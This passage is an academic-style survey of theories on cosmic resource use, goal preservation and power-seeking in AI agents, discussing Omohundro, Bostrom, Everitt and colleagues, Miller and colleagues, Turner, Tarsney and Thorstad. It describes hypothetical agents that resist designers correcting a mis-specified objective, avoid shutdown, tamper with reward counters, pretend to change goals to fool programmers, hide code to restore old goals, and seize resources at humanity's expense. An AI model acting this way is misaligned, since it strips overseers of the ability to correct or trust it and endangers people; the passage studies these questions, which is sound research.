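bits, where C is the heat needed to warm the matter by one degree and R is the matter's temperature divided by the background's. If the matter is at 6 kelvin and the background at 3, the second bracket equals about 0.31. If the civilisation waits until the background has cooled to 0.03 kelvin, it equals about 194, so waiting allows about 630 times as many erasures. A civilisation that used the difference at once, and then each new difference as it appeared, would gain almost nothing after the first round.

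Bennett and colleagues accept that most computation may happen in the far future. In their simple model, the number of erasures keeps growing as the background cools, though they are unsure whether this would hold in a realistic universe. But their argument removes the reason to leave everything unused until then, because matter today is far from an even temperature. A welfare maximiser could create good lives now and still save its final store of heat for later.

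A welfare maximiser would have just as much reason to acquire resources. Bennett and colleagues argue that a cooling universe gives a civilisation an extra motive to take control of matter, including inert matter that is otherwise useless, because the civilisation could build containers to trap background radiation and use that too.

### Burning the cosmic commons

The calculations so far treat each civilisation as a single agent. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) modelled competition among many groups of colonists. Colonists travel between "oases", such as stars, build up resources at each one, and then launch "seeds" to found new colonies. Whoever arrives first gets the oasis, and nobody can enforce a claim in advance. The colonists' values differ, and the process goes on long enough for the fastest to take over the frontier.

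Let G be the average number of new colonies that each colony founds. If G is above 1 at the frontier, some colonists can trade part of this growth for speed and still keep up their numbers. They pull ahead, and their descendants become the new frontier. This continues until the colonists at the frontier are travelling as fast as they can while keeping G at 1.

Suppose a colony launches 1,000 seeds and 10 of them succeed. A rival uses ten times the resources on each seed to make it faster, so it launches only 100, and one succeeds. The rival's numbers don't grow, but its seed arrives first. If it had used any resources to enjoy life, it would have had to launch slower or fewer seeds, and its descendants would have disappeared from the frontier.

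Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists who fall behind keep their ancestors' values, so they hurry after the frontier instead of building lasting civilisations. Many resources remain unused, and Hanson acknowledges he has not fully considered whether slower colonists with other values might later use them.

Bostrom raised a related worry in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). Beings who spend time on play, art or friendship could lose out to beings who spend everything on growth, unless a single authority keeps competition within limits.

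The colonists at Hanson's frontier don't undermine their own ends, because they have come to value speed. But a maximiser of total welfare might send out the first ships in the hope that the colonists' descendants would eventually create happy lives. If selection changed what those descendants wanted, they would keep expanding and never create those lives.

### Postponing welfare until the race is over

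A civilisation that wants happy lives can expand as fast as any rival and create those lives once there is nowhere left to claim. Its ships need to carry only some extra instructions about what to do at the end, which would take up very little room compared with the maps and designs that any such ship needs. If the instructions slowed the ships by one part in a trillion, the ships would be about four days behind after 10 billion light years, which would matter less than chance differences in the distances between stars.

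Because the universe is expanding, ships can reach only a limited region, so this tiny handicap never has time to grow large. Over an unlimited distance, it would eventually decide the race. Sandberg (2018) adds in *Space races* that Hanson's colonists make short hops over many generations, while ships that travel between galaxies would need only a few. Selection would then have fewer chances to change their values. Computers can also compare copies of their instructions and correct errors, which makes accidental changes much rarer than in living things.

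Sandberg also calculated how much mass and energy expansion would take. One solar system's supply could send more than five million kilograms of probes to every star in the reachable universe, at about 96% of the speed of light. That region contains about 10²² stars, so expansion would use a tiny fraction of the resources it gained. Using more energy to increase speed stops helping at some point, because fast probes break up when they hit dust. Sandberg found that a civilisation might still rationally use a great deal of its resources if it needed many spare probes for a dangerous route, or if it was racing a rival at the speed limit and each extra probe added a chance of winning.

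In one of Sandberg's examples, a group sets off with most of a solar system's resources and reaches a destination 200 light years away in 240 years. A poorer group would take 361 years if it left immediately, but it can arrive in 214 years if it first collects resources from nearby stars. To win the race, it must collect for between 7 and 40 years and then leave.

### Rivals who want only to expand

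Competition can still destroy much of what both sides want. Suppose one civilisation wants happy lives, another wants paperclips, and each will get 50 of the next 100 galaxies. If both burn 40% of each galaxy's resources to expand faster, each still gets 50 galaxies but has only 30 galaxies' worth of resources left. Both would gain from an agreement to slow down.

A rival that wants only to expand has no reason to accept such an agreement, because burning galaxies costs it nothing that it values. A welfare maximiser then has to decide how much to burn itself. In this invented example, the two compete for 100 galaxies:

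| Share of each galaxy burned for speed | Galaxies the maximiser reaches first | Galaxies' worth left for welfare |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
| 20% | 40 | 32 |
| 50% | 60 | 30 |
| All | 90 | 0 |

The maximiser does best by burning 20% and letting its rival take 60 galaxies. The rival leaves it with much less than it could have had alone, but the maximiser has not undermined its own goal, because every other option would have produced less welfare.

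A welfare maximiser may also have disadvantages that extra speed can't overcome. If the fastest way to expand involves creating minds that suffer, copying that method lowers the total. Protecting fragile biological people and checking that later generations still have the right goals also take resources, which a rival that cares about neither can use for growth.

How much this matters depends partly on whether defending a galaxy is easier than attacking one. If defence is easier, the maximiser can keep whatever it reaches first. If attack is easier, it may have to devote a lot of its resources to weapons for as long as the rival exists. Sandberg and colleagues suggest that defenders could threaten to destroy their resources rather than surrender them, so that an invader would gain nothing. That threat wouldn't deter an invader who wanted the resources destroyed.

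Hanson (2008) later wrote that our descendants' behaviour at the colonisation frontier depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. That era may have to come early because, as Sandberg notes, civilisations can no longer enforce rules once their members are very far apart. But an authority that could prevent anyone from building a purely expansionist rival could also impose bad aims of its own.

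### When the frontier closes

Within roughly 100 billion years, the expansion of the universe will make travel between clusters of galaxies impossible, so a civilisation can know in advance that its opportunity to spread between them will end. A maximiser of total welfare would then have no reason to keep preparing to spread further, and would use its resources to create good lives or save some resources until the universe is colder. A civilisation that had come to value spreading for its own sake would still have no reason to make anyone happy.

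A civilisation would also eventually stop waiting for colder surroundings in the other cosmologies that Sandberg and colleagues consider. If the temperature had no lower limit, it would wait until its own heat mattered more than the heat of its surroundings, or until its matter or black holes began to decay. If the universe were going to tear itself apart, the civilisation would use its energy before that happened.

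A maximiser with accurate beliefs would therefore eventually create the welfare it had put off, provided it survived, kept control of its resources and passed its aim unchanged to its successors.

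## Whether an optimiser keeps its objective fixed

A civilisation that plans to create happy lives a trillion years from now will do so only if it still wants to by then. Some AI researchers think capable agents would protect their objectives without anyone telling them to, a tendency known as *goal preservation*. Some philosophers reply that an agent can drop its goal without being irrational. An agent would also sometimes achieve more of its goal by giving it up.

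### The standard argument

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their objectives, which he called *utility functions*. An agent judges a change to its objective as it judges any other choice, by how well the result would serve its present objective. A change would usually serve that objective worse, because the agent would then work towards something else.

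The agent's 100-unit fund doubles each period, and the agent has three periods in which to spend it. Suppose that in period 1 it could rewrite itself to want a large fund instead of welfare.

| | Wants welfare in period 3 | Wants a large fund in period 3 |
|---|---|---|
| What it does in period 3 | Spends 400 units | Keeps 400 units |
| Total welfare | 400 | 0 |
| Fund at the end | 0 | 400 |

An agent that now wants welfare compares 400 with 0 in the middle row and keeps its objective. The argument works equally well for an agent that started out wanting a large fund, which would compare the figures in the bottom row and refuse to start wanting welfare.

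The agent would also give up some units to protect its goal. If there were a 10% chance of a fault switching its goal from welfare to the fund, its expected total would fall from 400 to 360. It would therefore give up as much as 10 units in period 1 to prevent the fault, since the remaining 90 would grow to 360.

In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a talk about the paper, Omohundro imagined an AI that loves books until a random error, or a suggestion from a malicious arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. He expected AI systems to write their goals down explicitly to avoid such changes. Designers may leave a goal implicit in a complicated program, and an agent that keeps rewriting the program could lose the goal without noticing.

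Bostrom makes the same argument under the name "goal-content integrity". He applies it only to final goals, because an agent will routinely change its means as it learns more. He also thinks that for software, keeping the goal is in a sense more basic than survival. For example, the total would still be 400 if the agent with the fund shut down and left everything to a successor that wanted welfare, but it would be zero if the agent survived and wanted something else.

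### Which objective scores the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when the argument holds. In their model, an agent acts in a series of steps. At each step it does something in the world and also chooses the objective it will have at the next step. An objective gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and the agent discounts later scores by a factor γ for each step of delay. The agents in the model differ in how they evaluate the future:

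- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the objective it will have by then.
- An *ignorant* agent scores every step by its present objective, but assumes that it will go on choosing as it does now, whatever it does to itself.
- A *realistic* agent scores every step by its present objective, and predicts that its later self will act on whatever objective it then has.

Let u₁ be the agent's objective at step 1, u₂ its objective at step 2 and so on, and let h₁, h₂ and so on be everything that has happened by the end of each step. At step 1, a hedonistic agent maximises the expected value of

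u₂(h₁) + γu₃(h₂) + γ²u₄(h₃) + …

while the other two maximise the expected value of

u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an AI that plays chess by typing its moves. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its objective, by typing a command instead of a move, with one that always gives a score of 1. Suppose the AI wins 60% of its games while it is trying to win and 10% once it stops trying, a win scores 1, and each game counts for 10% less than the one before.

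| Agent | Expected score if it keeps its objective | Expected score if it changes it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Changes it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keeps it |

The realistic agent's 1.5 consists of 0.6 for the present game, which it would still play properly, and 0.9 for all the later games.

Everitt and colleagues prove that these results are general. No agent in the model can score more than 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here, and a hedonistic agent gets that maximum by switching to an objective that every outcome satisfies. After that, it may act only to survive and keep getting high scores, which could make it hard to stop, or it may be indifferent to being turned off.

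An ignorant agent assigns equal value to any two plans that differ only in how it modifies itself, so it might change itself for no reason. It might also wreck itself by accident, because any damage to its hardware counts as self-modification in the model. One of the paper's examples is a Mars rover that runs into a rock and damages its computer.

A realistic agent may rewrite itself, but every later version will still choose the best actions by the original objective. The proof is that an agent that chooses well now would not replace itself with a version that chooses worse, because it could have left itself as it was. The next version therefore also chooses well, and the same reasoning applies to each version after that. Everitt and colleagues admit that this is nearly a tautology, since such agents maximise their original objective.

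The computer scientist Bill Hibbard gave an earlier proof in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). He showed that his agent, which would modify itself only if it expected a strict improvement, never modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues point out that this would also hold for an ignorant agent, because changing itself never looks better to it than staying the same. Their own theorem does not need the strict-improvement condition, so it shows that a realistic agent stays safe even if it chooses at random between equally good options.

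A maximiser of total welfare counts the welfare that actually occurs, even if its own goals have changed by then. If it also predicts how a changed version of itself would behave, it is a realistic agent. The theorem assumes that the agent knows how each action would change it. An agent with unsound beliefs about its successors could still go wrong, as the agents in the procrastination paradox do.

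The theorem also doesn't rule out one kind of cheating. If the chess AI's objective counts the wins that the chess program reports, a realistic agent might tamper with the program. Omohundro described a robot whose objective is to raise a number in its memory that records its wins, so it raises the number without playing. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, argue that such a machine hasn't abandoned its goal, which was always to raise the number, and that its designers were wrong to think its goal was to win.

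### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that *means-rationality*, or taking suitable means to one's ends, doesn't require an agent to keep its goals. In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day, and she doesn't press it.

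On the first day, Marian wants the wall to be blue and paints it. On the second day she stops painting, but by then she no longer has that goal. She never fails to pursue a goal while she has it, so according to Southan and colleagues she is never means-irrational.

They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and they don't predict that AI systems will drop their goals. They also accept that an agent might have good reasons to want one thing rather than another, which they call *ends-rationality*. But instrumental convergence is supposed to hold for agents with almost any ends, however strange, so its defenders cannot assume that an agent has good reasons for its ends.

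Critics have replied that Marian makes her mistake on the first day, because she will need her goal on the second day just as much as she will need paint. If she had only enough paint for one day and the shop would be closed on the second, she would be irrational on the first day if she bought no more, even though the wall would not be left half-finished until the second.

Southan and colleagues answer that a goal is a special kind of means. Without paint, Marian would fail at something she still wanted to do, whereas without the goal she would have nothing to fail at. The critics respond that failure is the wrong test, because someone can take every sensible step and still fail because it rains, or take none and succeed by luck. Marian is irrational because she knowingly omits something needed to make the wall blue while she still wants it to be blue.

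The critics are right about a goal like Marian's, which concerns the wall and not her own state of mind, but other goals are less clear. Southan and colleagues also describe Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake when someone presents it to her. She gives up the goal on Monday night and declines a slice on Tuesday. If she only wanted cake on days when she felt like eating it, she has lost nothing. But if on Monday she wanted never to refuse cake, giving up the goal was a bad choice by the standard she had then.

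A second reply is that whether an agent keeps its goal depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose an AI can make 10 paperclips today by either of two methods, one of which also changes its goal to baking cakes. If it counts only today's paperclips, it has no reason to prefer either method. But if it can make 10 paperclips a day for 100 days and counts them all, keeping its goal yields 1,000 and changing it yields 10. An AI that never looked beyond its next action might well drop its goal, but it would also be bad at most kinds of planning.

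Total welfare includes the welfare of people who will live after an agent has dropped the objective of maximising it. A maximiser that considers dropping this objective therefore finds that total welfare would be lower if it did, and keeps the objective. The timing problem applies to agents that have goals in a looser sense, who intend to bring something about and take steps towards it but don't rank whole futures by how much of it each contains.

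Some critics expect AI systems to protect their goals anyway, because people often do and because nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that don't. One of the paper's co-authors found this plausible but considered it a different argument. The critics' argument relies on what AI systems are likely to resemble, whereas the instrumental convergence thesis is meant to cover minds quite unlike any that exist today.

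### Keeping desires chosen at random

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks whether we should expect an agent to keep its desires when we know nothing about what they are. He imagines a rational agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. In one example, the agent will later choose between two prizes, A and B. Before that, it can keep its desires or adopt new ones that would make it choose A. The agent may also care which desires it has, so it may value getting A with its old desires differently from getting A with the new ones.

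An agent that keeps its desires gets whichever of the two prizes it prefers, but if it changes them, it can only get A. Gallow finds that it will keep them more than half the time. If the values of the three possible outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so the agent keeps its desires in two cases out of three. With nine prizes, it would do so in nine cases out of ten.

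Gallow expects the same bias in many other decisions, but not all. As an exception, he describes an agent that wants only to push the left of two buttons as many times as possible. Pushing the left button makes it want to push only the right one, and pushing the right button reverses the change. If it pushes ten times, it will push the left button five times. It could keep its original desire by never pushing the left button, but then it would get nothing it wanted.

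The result describes a tendency across randomly chosen desires, and Gallow does not estimate how often an agent would face decisions that favour keeping its desires. Designers don't choose objectives at random either, so the two-thirds figure is not a forecast about any real system.

### When an end recommends its own removal

Everitt and colleagues assume that what an agent observes never depends on how it has changed itself. This excludes cases in which other people treat the agent differently because of what it wants. Miller and colleagues argue that in such cases an *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a machine able to reason about any subject, might replace its objective, but only if it expected the change to serve the old objective better than keeping it would. An AGI will usually do this only if it cares how others treat it and they can at least partly see what it wants.

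Changing its objective can sometimes be the best way for an agent to achieve the objective it already has. Miller and colleagues describe a villain with a gun and a scanner that reads objectives, who threatens to shoot the agent and destroy everything it values unless it changes what it wants. The agent can't protect what it values by keeping its old objective and acting as if it had the new one, because the scanner would reveal the pretence.

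Like the gun, the need to be trusted can give an agent a reason to change its objective. The investor who refused to lend to a welfare maximiser would lend if the agent could give itself a penalty of more than 300 units for failing to repay him, and prove that it had done so. The agent would then create 500 units of welfare instead of 400. Bostrom suggests that an agent might come to value keeping its commitments for its own sake, and let others verify this, so that they would make deals with it.

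Miller and colleagues imagine an AGI that wants only paperclips. Its programmers may shut it down because it might one day turn them into paperclips. The AGI considers promising to look after them, but they would realise that it would break the promise once it no longer feared them. So it changes its objective to give equal weight to paperclips and its programmers' wishes.

The agent also considers pretending to change, but decides that the programmers would probably catch it. Suppose it could make a million paperclips if it cared about nothing else, half a million if it really changed, and none if they turned it off. Pretending would produce more paperclips on average than really changing only if it had a better than even chance of fooling them. By the end of the story, the agent is powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, but it no longer wants to. It has still served its original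 objective better than if it had refused to change and the programmers had turned it off.

Later the AGI worries that it might have to give in to blackmail if someone threatened to destroy a large number of paperclips. It therefore changes its objective again, so that giving in would be enormously bad by its own standard, and makes sure potential blackmailers know this. They then have little to gain by threatening it.

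This protection can also lead to losses. Suppose blackmailers demand 30 units and will destroy 100 if they don't get them. An agent that always gives in loses 30 each time. An agent that never gives in loses nothing when its reputation deters a blackmailer, but loses 100 when one carries out the threat anyway. Refusing is better on average only if the agent's reputation deters more than 70% of blackmailers.

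Blackmail is also hard to define precisely enough to write into an objective. Miller and colleagues imagine two agents who must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one would hate to receive less than $80, it will probably get $80, but if both would, they will both get nothing. Demanding $80 this way looks close to blackmail, while asking for $50 seems reasonable, as does a café refusing to hand over a coffee until the customer pays.

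Honesty can also leave an agent worse off. Suppose an agent defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows it is strong will go away, one who knows it is weak will destroy it, and one who can't tell will raid the fields. If the agent can lie, the attacker learns nothing from what it says and always raids the fields. If everyone knows that the agent can't lie, the attacker can infer from its silence that the castle is weak, so the agent loses the castle half the time. With losses of 10 for a raid and 100 for the castle, being unable to lie raises the agent's average loss from 10 to 50.

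An agent that nobody else could harm or help would have no such reasons to change its objective. Miller and colleagues expect the greatest changes where many equally powerful agents compete and any small disadvantage is fatal. An agent there might gradually replace almost all of its original objective with one that helped it bargain and form alliances.

In a few cases, an agent has reason to change its objective even if nobody else is watching. Omohundro describes an agent whose objective is to maximise how long its stored objective has the value zero, which it would achieve by rewriting the stored objective. Bostrom describes an agent whose goal is to become someone with certain values, such as compassion. Both also note that an agent might delete a part of its objective that it expects never to need, if storing that part takes a lot of resources.

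### Two changes that reverse a goal

Even if each change to an agent's objective serves the objective it has at the time, the series of changes can undermine its original objective. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, an AGI that wants paperclips forms an alliance with one that wants thumbtacks. To trust each other, they adopt a shared objective that weights the two equally. Later they unexpectedly meet a powerful third AGI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt the same preferences.

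Suppose fighting would leave the universe with 100 paperclips and 100 thumbtacks, and giving in would leave it with 300 thumbtacks and no paperclips. The shared objective gives each item half a point, so fighting scores 100 and giving in scores 150, and they give in. The first AGI began by wanting as many paperclips as possible and now wants there to be none, although it agreed to both changes.

The agent undermined its original end because it did not foresee the third AGI. Miller and colleagues suggest that it could have protected itself by making the first change on the condition that it would never change again unless the original objective also favoured doing so. It would then have fought, since fighting scores 100 by its original objective and giving in scores zero.

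Allies might object to other ways of protecting the old objective. The thumbtack maximiser wants its partner's new interest in thumbtacks to last, but the partner would originally have preferred to drop it once the alliance stopped being useful. Miller and colleagues think an agent might hide a program in itself that later restores its old objective. After changing, the agent would no longer want the old objective back, so it would use resources to search its own code for such a program. Allies who suspected a hidden program would trust the agent less, so it would benefit less from changing.

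### Errors in a fixed objective

Goal preservation would prevent some cases in which a means replaces an end. A welfare maximiser that could foresee the danger would refuse to start valuing its fund as an end in itself, and it would try to stop its descendants from valuing expansion more than happy lives.

But an agent has the same reason to keep a bad objective. Suppose the designers of the fund wanted welfare but told the agent to maximise the size of the fund, because that was easier to measure. In period 2 they notice the mistake and try to correct it. Measured by the agent's current objective, the correction would reduce its score from 400 to 0, so it has reason to resist. It would even give up most of the fund to stop them, as long as some of it was left at the end.

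Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this problem with realistic agents and two others. Designers may want an agent to keep improving its objective as it learns what people value, but a realistic agent would judge each new version by the present one, so it would prefer to stop learning. Designers may also want it to try unfamiliar actions to learn how the world works. Such experiments usually lower the score the agent expects, so it may rewrite itself to stop making them. It could then keep a false belief that an experiment would have corrected, and achieve less of its objective.

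People seem more willing to let their ends change. Bostrom suggests this may often be because they don't know exactly what their ends are. Someone who has always tried to maximise pleasure may come to think that a good life also requires knowing the truth. If she had wanted people to have good lives all along, only her beliefs have changed, and she can act differently while keeping the same end. If pleasure itself was her end, the change is a loss by that standard.

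Designers should want a fixed objective if they think later changes are more likely to spoil it than to correct a mistake in it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that they have written the wrong objective. If they can change it later, they will correct any mistake, but there is a 5% chance that an accident or an intruder will spoil it. The agent ends up with the right objective 95% of the time if they can change it and 80% if they can't. If they were 99% sure that they had written the right objective, keeping it fixed would be safer. A maximiser would not make this comparison for them, because it would judge both options by the objective it already has.

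## Theorems on whether most goals lead to seeking power and resources

A maximiser that keeps its objective still needs the means to achieve it, and people may already be using them. AI researchers have imagined machines taking those means by force, and since 2016 several have tried to prove that agents with a wide range of goals would do this.

### Two machines that use up the Earth

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about prime numbers, might turn the Earth into supercomputers to speed up its search. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) uses his example to introduce its theorems. In LessWrong's version, *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, the machine uses up the solar system and wipes out humanity in the process.

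In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI model Claude proved the hypothesis without destroying the Earth. But Minsky's point doesn't depend on how much computing the proof takes. A machine whose only goal is a proof, and which doesn't know how hard it will be to find, has a reason to collect more computers and no reason to leave anything for people.

Finding a proof might not stop the machine either. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a proof with 17 million lines of code, which independent mathematicians checked with several programs the next day. A machine whose goal was to be as certain as possible that its proof was correct could keep building computers to recheck it.

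Bostrom's paperclip maximiser never finishes, because it can always turn more matter into paperclips. It doesn't hate people, but their losses don't count in its objective. They do count for an agent that maximises total welfare. If it takes someone's land, the total falls by however much welfare that person loses. This gives the agent a reason to leave people alone, but a large enough gain in welfare elsewhere can outweigh it.

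### Stripping a region for energy

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model a universe made of separate regions. At each step, the agent chooses an action in every region. Some actions require resources and others produce them, and the agent can use resources from one region in another. The agent scores each region's final state and tries to maximise the total score.

Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region, so that every state of that region gets the same score. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every best plan takes resources from the region if the agent can get more out of it than it puts in, and if the extra resources let the agent score higher elsewhere than it otherwise could. Any plan that leaves the region alone is worse than one that takes the resources, because taking them raises the score elsewhere without changing the region's own score.

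Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the example of a "Bit Universe", where each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a bit, which destroys it and releases one unit of energy, or spend one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, but may weight some regions more than others. If a region has no weight and there are enough 0s elsewhere, the agent burns every bit in that region, or all but one. If the region has some weight, the agent leaves at most one 0 there and burns or changes the rest. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that in both cases, people who lived in the region and wanted anything other than a row of 1s would be disappointed.

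The result is better for people if the agent's objective is their welfare. Let each 1 be a person with a good life and each 0 be matter that supports nobody. A maximiser of total welfare counts everyone equally, so all regions have the same weight. Suppose there are four 1s and six 0s. The agent does best by burning three 0s to turn the other three into 1s, for a total of seven people. If it started by burning a person, it could reach only six.

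The people are safe because a bit can support at most one life, so no other use of their matter would produce more welfare. Outside the Bit Universe, an agent might be able to support many new lives with the resources one person uses.

A further theorem covers agents that care about a region only to a limited extent. Let Δ be the difference between the highest and lowest scores the region could have. If its resources would raise the score elsewhere by more than Δ, every best plan takes some of them. Suppose the people in a region could have a total welfare of anywhere from 0 to 1,000. If their resources would produce 1,500 units elsewhere, the agent takes at least some. If they would produce 800, the theorem doesn't determine whether the agent takes any, because it might be able to take them without reducing the people's welfare much. The theorem also doesn't show how much harm the agent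 does, since putting up a solar panel in an empty field counts as taking resources.

The physicist Frank Tipler has suggested that powerful machines would leave people alone because space has so many resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that a maximiser would take the resources in space and then the Earth's, unless taking them used more resources than it yielded. Each square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it holds about 100 million joules. Other critics expect machines to trade with people. In the model, the agent trades only while it gains more from trade than from force, so people's safety depends on how well they can resist.

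Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is unrealistic because it can find the best possible plan and isn't part of the world it acts on. They expect a less perfect agent to strip a region of its resources if it can work out how.

### Rearranging an agent's rewards

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues published theorems that don't require a world divided into regions. As Thorstad describes their model, an agent moves among a finite number of states. Each state gives it a reward, and it discounts later rewards by a factor γ per step. The power of a state *s* measures how well the agent could do from there, averaged over the different rewards it might have:

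power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(*s*) − R(*s*)]

V(*s*) is the largest discounted total that the agent can collect starting from *s*. The formula subtracts R(*s*), the reward for *s* itself, because power concerns only what the agent can still affect. The first factor keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Turner and colleagues compare states by counting the ways of rearranging the rewards. Suppose a robot can shut down or go to one of three rooms and stay there, and the four outcomes have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Shutting down has the highest reward in six of the 24 possible orders, and one of the rooms has it in the other 18, so most orders give the robot a reason to stay on.

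Turner and colleagues' general theorem covers two actions that lead to separate parts of the world. Suppose the futures available after the first action include a copy of those available after the second, with some states swapped. Then, whatever the rewards are, at least as many ways of rearranging them among the states favour the first action as favour the second. Turner and colleagues inferred that optimal agents would tend to avoid shutdown. They also conjectured that agents that discount future rewards very little would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

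Thorstad tests this way of counting by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep. The agent can move around Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, most rearrangements of the rewards favour going there. So either designers can remove the danger by offering agents a Dreamland, or a sensible agent will see that all the ways of counting sheep are much the same. In the second case, we can't infer much about what the agent will do from the number of available states.

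A maximiser of total welfare would see Dreamland in the second way. If counting sheep affects nobody's welfare, a thousand sheep-counting states are worth no more to it than one. It would also shut down without resistance if the total would be just as high without it.

### Small biases in random desires

Gallow, who found that an agent with randomly chosen desires will usually keep them, asks what else such an agent would tend to do. He allows it to care about its acts as well as their results. For example, an agent that wants to calculate the digits of π may not want to stop calculating, even to seize resources that would speed up the work. In a single choice between two acts, an agent with random desires is equally likely to prefer either one. Some acts become more likely than others only when the agent has more options or makes a series of choices.

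With three or more acts to choose from, the agent is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves little to chance. Suppose one act has a single certain outcome, a second has two equally likely outcomes and a third has four. If the values of all seven outcomes are independent draws from the same bell curve, the agent picks these acts about 38%, 33% and 29% of the time. Gallow gives the same percentages in an illustration. A single outcome may be very good or very bad, while good and bad outcomes tend to cancel out in an average of four, so the certain act is more often the best of the three and also more often the worst.

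It isn't clear that this bias would make an agent seek power. Gallow points out that an agent may leave more to chance if it makes itself more intelligent or attacks humanity than if it doesn't. It may find it hard to predict what it will do once it is more intelligent, and the result of an attack would depend on how people fought back.

The agent is also more likely to make choices that lead to further choices. Suppose there is a different prize on each of 100 days, and the game ends when the agent takes one. If each prize is equally likely to be its favourite, there is only a 1% chance that its favourite comes first, so it almost always passes up the first prize. Unlike in the puzzle of the wine that keeps improving, the agent stops when its favourite prize comes up.

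An agent can favour having further choices without favouring survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Suppose the game has ten rounds. The agent has 11 possible plans, because it can stop before any round or play them all. Ten of these plans begin with playing, so if the agent is equally likely to adopt each plan, it will probably start by risking its life.

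These biases make some acts more likely than others, but even the most likely act may be improbable. People asked to name a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

### More options and near-absolute power

Tarsney is more sympathetic to the view that power attracts most agents. He describes an agent's position by the *lotteries* it can bring about. A lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome, and an agent with more power can bring about a wider range of lotteries. Like Gallow, he treats an agent's goals as random, but he doesn't assume that the values of different outcomes are independent. He assumes only that no outcome is more likely than another to be the one the agent wants, that no set of goals is ruled out in advance, and that the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

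Tarsney compares four ways of defining a more powerful position, and proves how such an agent would choose under each.

| What the more powerful position offers | How the agent chooses |
|---|---|
| Every lottery available in the other position, and others besides | More likely to choose it |
| Room to improve on each of the other position's lotteries in any direction | Almost certain to choose it |
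| A copy of the other position's lotteries with some outcomes swapped, and others besides | At least as likely to choose it as the other |
| Room to improve on each lottery in such a copy in any direction | More likely to choose it |

Survival roughly fits the first definition, because an agent that survives can do nothing, which has about the same result as dying, but can also do other things. Free information fits too, since an agent can always ignore it. Money or computing power may fit the second definition if it helps with whatever the agent might try to do. In that case, any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes will accept some risk of a bad result to get it, although the risk may have to be very small.

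Most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others, so these definitions often don't rank the options. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In position A, the agent can rule out one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. In position B, it can raise the chance of one outcome to 25%, with the other nine equally likely.

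| The agent's goal | Chance of success in A | Chance of success in B |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid one terrible outcome | 100% | 92% |
| Get the one outcome it wants | 11% | 25% |

An agent that is easy to please chooses A, and one that is hard to please chooses B. To predict which choice is more likely, we need to know what kinds of goals agents tend to have.

This problem disappears for an agent with *absolute power*, which can bring about any outcome with certainty, so no other position could serve its goals better. Tarsney thinks real agents could at most come close to absolute power, but coming close would be nearly as attractive. If future AI systems have a good chance of getting such power, they will be tempted to seek it unless their prospects without it are already very good or the downsides of seeking it are very large. Tarsney thinks his results may predict little in a world of many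 rivals, where even the strongest can't expect to control everything.

A person can have power in Tarsney's sense without anyone else losing out. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each give way if anyone asked for different toppings, so each of them has absolute power over the order. Power becomes contested when people want different things and refuse to give way.

### From a useful means to a catastrophe

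Thorstad's 2026 paper is the most direct criticism of these arguments. He argues that agents may not pursue power just because it would be useful. Money from a bank robbery would be useful to him, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank. He adds that even a general tendency to pursue power wouldn't show that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. He hopes to be paid every month, and money is a form of power, but very few people try to rule the world. To predict a catastrophe, one has to show that many agents would pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost control of its future.

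Thorstad also denies that rearranging an agent's values shows how it is likely to behave. Suppose someone gives a value of 1 to helping an old woman across the street and −100 to robbing her. If these values were swapped, they would rob her, but it doesn't follow that they could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more rearrangements that favour a crime, without making the person any more dangerous. Thorstad thinks the same may be true of AI systems that learn their values through reasonably good training.

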